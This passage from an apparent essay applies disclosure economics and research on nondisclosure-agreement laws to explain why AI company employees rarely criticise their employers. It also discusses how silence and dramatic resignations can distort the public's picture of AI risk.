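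Suppose Halden has tested a model and given it a safety score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each score equally likely. If the public assumed that an unpublished score was an average one, 3, Halden would publish a 4 or a 5. The public would then realise that silence meant a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so Halden would publish a 3 as well. Silence would now mean a 1 or a 2, so Halden would also publish a 2. Only a 1 would then go unpublished, and the public would know that silence meant a 1.

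Economists call this process unravelling. *Unravelling result* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, lists two conditions for it: the audience knows that the person deciding whether to disclose the information always has it, and disclosing it costs nothing.

Both conditions often fail for AI companies. Suppose publishing the score would hurt Halden as much as losing 1.2 points, perhaps because the details would help a competitor. Halden would then hide a 1 or a 2. The public would treat its silence as a 1.5, which is better for Halden than publishing a 2 and being left with 0.8. Now suppose publishing does no such harm, but Halden runs the test only half the time. Because a silent Halden may have no score to publish, the public estimates its model at about 2.6, and Halden again hides a 1 or a 2. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) reaches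 a similar conclusion for company managers, who disclose only sufficiently good news when disclosure is costly or investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything.

The argument is weaker still for employees. Petra could lose her job by speaking, and outsiders may not know whether she ever saw the test. The apple seller loses money when buyers assume the worst about his boxes, so he has a reason to disclose what is in them. If the public assumes the worst about Halden, most of the damage falls on Halden, and Petra may prefer her small share of it to the trouble of speaking.

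Grossman's result also requires claims that buyers can check. They can check a promise that a box holds ten oranges, but not a promise that it will "make the buyer happy". "Our model is safe" is closer to the second kind, so a company can say it without giving sceptical readers much to test.

Real audiences may not be suspicious enough of silence. *When Public Signals Backfire*, a 2026 working paper, describes a laboratory experiment in which people saw a public signal that was correlated with what someone else privately knew. When the signal was more favourable, the informed person disclosed less, and people who heard nothing made more favourable guesses. The signal could leave them less informed than if they had never seen it. A company with a reputation for caution might benefit in the same way, because readers who already trust it would be less likely to wonder what it had left out.

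### Why concealed agreements mislead careful readers

Suppose Petra has left Halden and would normally reveal a serious problem 90% of the time, but she has signed a nondisparagement agreement that cuts this to 5%. If the journalist knows about the agreement, she gives Petra's silence almost no weight and puts the chance of a problem at 19%. If the agreement is concealed and the journalist has never heard of such agreements, she puts the chance at 2%, which is too low by a factor of about eight even though her reasoning is sound.

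Once people learn that such agreements exist, they also start to doubt those who never signed one. If the journalist thinks that one former employee in three is bound, and can't tell which, her estimate should be about 9% when any of them is silent. That is too high for someone who is free to speak and too low for someone who is bound. Those who are free could say so, but few of those on the list of former OpenAI staff had done so by May 2024.

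Extreme scepticism works for Milgrom's buyer only if the buyer can detect that something is missing. A journalist who assumed the worst about every quiet former employee would also suspect many who had nothing to report. Letting signers reveal a ban on criticism therefore helps outsiders even if the ban stays in force.

### What changed when three states narrowed these agreements

The best evidence that contracts change what outsiders hear comes from reviews of ordinary jobs. In 2019 and 2020, new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using broad nondisclosure agreements to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct at work. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) examined about 3.65 million reviews posted between January 2015 and June 2021, before and after these changes. The reviews came from Glassdoor, where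 current and former staff anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars.

The researchers did not know which reviewers had signed an agreement, so they used a survey of 33,000 workers to estimate how common the agreements were in each of 15 industries. The estimates ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services.

The states that passed the laws also passed other measures against harassment and raised their minimum wages, so comparing reviews before and after the laws could not isolate their effect. Sockin and colleagues therefore compared the change in ratings between industries where agreements were common and industries where they were rare, then compared that gap with the same gap in other states. If ratings in the high-agreement industries fell by 0.15 stars relative to other industries in California, for example, but by only 0.03 in states without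 a new law, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.12 stars. A measure that improved every Californian workplace equally would not affect this estimate.

They published a revised version in 2026, and the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises its results. Average ratings fell by about 6%, and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on the drawbacks of their jobs and no more on the advantages. Ratings fell mostly at firms that already had low ones, which made the differences between good and bad employers easier to see. If AI companies' contracts work similarly, they may make it harder to tell careless companies from careful ones.

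The effects are fairly small. In the 2022 version, ratings fell by about 5%, or 0.16 stars, and harassment came up in about four more reviews per thousand. But people who left low ratings became 23% less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

The researchers could not tell when any misconduct happened, so the new complaints might partly reflect new misconduct. They think this unlikely, because people can report old experiences at any time and employers have less reason to behave badly once their staff can talk. New Jersey's law, the narrowest of the three, had no statistically significant effect by itself. When the researchers assigned the laws to randomly chosen states 500 times, 5% of the trials produced a larger fall than the real one, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. They attributed 20 to 30% of the effect to news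 coverage of the agreements and could not identify what caused the rest. They also could not separate the effects of nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms.

Two other studies support this conclusion. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that after states weakened these agreements, the press published more articles about the affected firms, and the articles were more negative. Cheng, Li and Yang found in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* that whistleblowers prompted more federal safety inspections. But all three studies appear to rely on much the same wave of state laws, so if something else changed in those states at the same time, it could have biased all three results.

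The size of the effect in AI is hard to estimate. Anonymity already gave Glassdoor's reviewers some protection, so contracts might matter more for a researcher who wants to criticise a safety test under her own name. But Beth Barnes thought the clause in OpenAI's exit agreement had held her back less than other pressures had. Laws like these would also not cover many concerns about AI. California's law was in force for most of the time OpenAI used its exit agreements, but it covered only unlawful acts in the workplace, and only contracts that people signed to get or keep a job, or to receive a raise or bonus.

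### Which criticism reaches the public

Employees probably drop small concerns first, because these are the least likely to seem worth the trouble of raising, and laws with high thresholds do little to change that. The interviews with 40 office workers show that people keep ordinary complaints to themselves, but extending this to AI companies is an inference, because nobody has a list of what their employees chose not to mention. The public statements of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with it. Employees talked about extinction, the race between companies and military contracts, and hardly anyone identified a badly run test. Confidentiality rules could also explain this, since the details of a test are more likely to be secret than an opinion about the race.

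If the inference is right, the public record contains grave warnings and a good deal of praise, with little in between. Readers would then know little about how the companies differ, because staff at every company can believe the race is dangerous, while only some will have seen a manager cut a test short.

There is better evidence that named critics tend to have left their companies. Six of the seven people who signed the critical open letter of 2024 under their own names were former employees of the companies concerned. Most of the people who publicly criticised their own company in 2025 and 2026 were also leaving or had left, though Achiam, Hubinger and Marks were not. On Glassdoor, by contrast, current employees wrote 54% of the reviews that Sockin and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough, because those reviews include praise and the website rewards people for posting. Still, it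 suggests that current employees will describe their workplaces if they can do so anonymously.

Relying on former employees for criticism limits what the public can learn. Someone who left six months ago may know nothing about the models her former company is testing now, and readers may suspect her of a grudge. People who resign in protest are also likely to be more worried than the colleagues who stay, so their views are a poor guide to what a typical employee thinks.

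A third possible distortion is that employees criticise other companies more readily than their own. Petra has no contract with Halden's rival and owns none of its shares, and her managers may be pleased if she finds fault with it. But she knows far less about it. Suppose the staff of each company know of ten faults in their own company and two in the other, and they publish one of the ten and one of the two. Half of the published criticism of each company then comes from people who knew of only two of its faults.

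The evidence for this distortion is weak, and nobody has counted such remarks. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish rivals' vulnerabilities is evidence against it, and researchers who may want a job at another company have reason to be polite about it. There is clearer evidence that employees criticise the industry as a whole, as they did in the July 2026 letter.

### When departures make a danger look larger

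Silence can lead the public to underestimate a danger, but a dramatic resignation can have the opposite effect. The earlier arithmetic assumed that nobody raises a false alarm, but employees can be sincerely mistaken. Suppose Halden has 200 employees who might go public, and the chance of a serious problem is again 20%. Each would sound the alarm 3% of the time if the problem were real and 1% of the time if it were not. Even with no problem, there is an 87% chance that at least one employee will sound the alarm. Learning only that someone has done so should therefore raise the journalist's estimate from 20% to about 22%.

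The number of alarms is more informative. When employees decide independently, she should expect about six alarms if the problem is real and two if it isn't. If five employees go public because the first one did, she learns less than she would from five independent warnings. Specific evidence she can check is more informative than the number of alarms.

Departures can also suggest more agreement than exists. In 2026 one OpenAI researcher resigned over advertising, Liguori left Google over military contracts, and Coxon left Anthropic over the race to superintelligence. Someone who counted these departures could conclude that insiders increasingly agreed about the danger, although only Coxon's main complaint was losing control of AI. Less worried employees have no resignation for newspapers to report, and readers tend to see the most alarming part of what a critic says, as they did with Achiam's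 posts.

These errors don't cancel out. A reader who makes up for employees' silence by trusting every resignation letter may become too confident that insiders expect a catastrophe, and still won't know which company shortened its tests.
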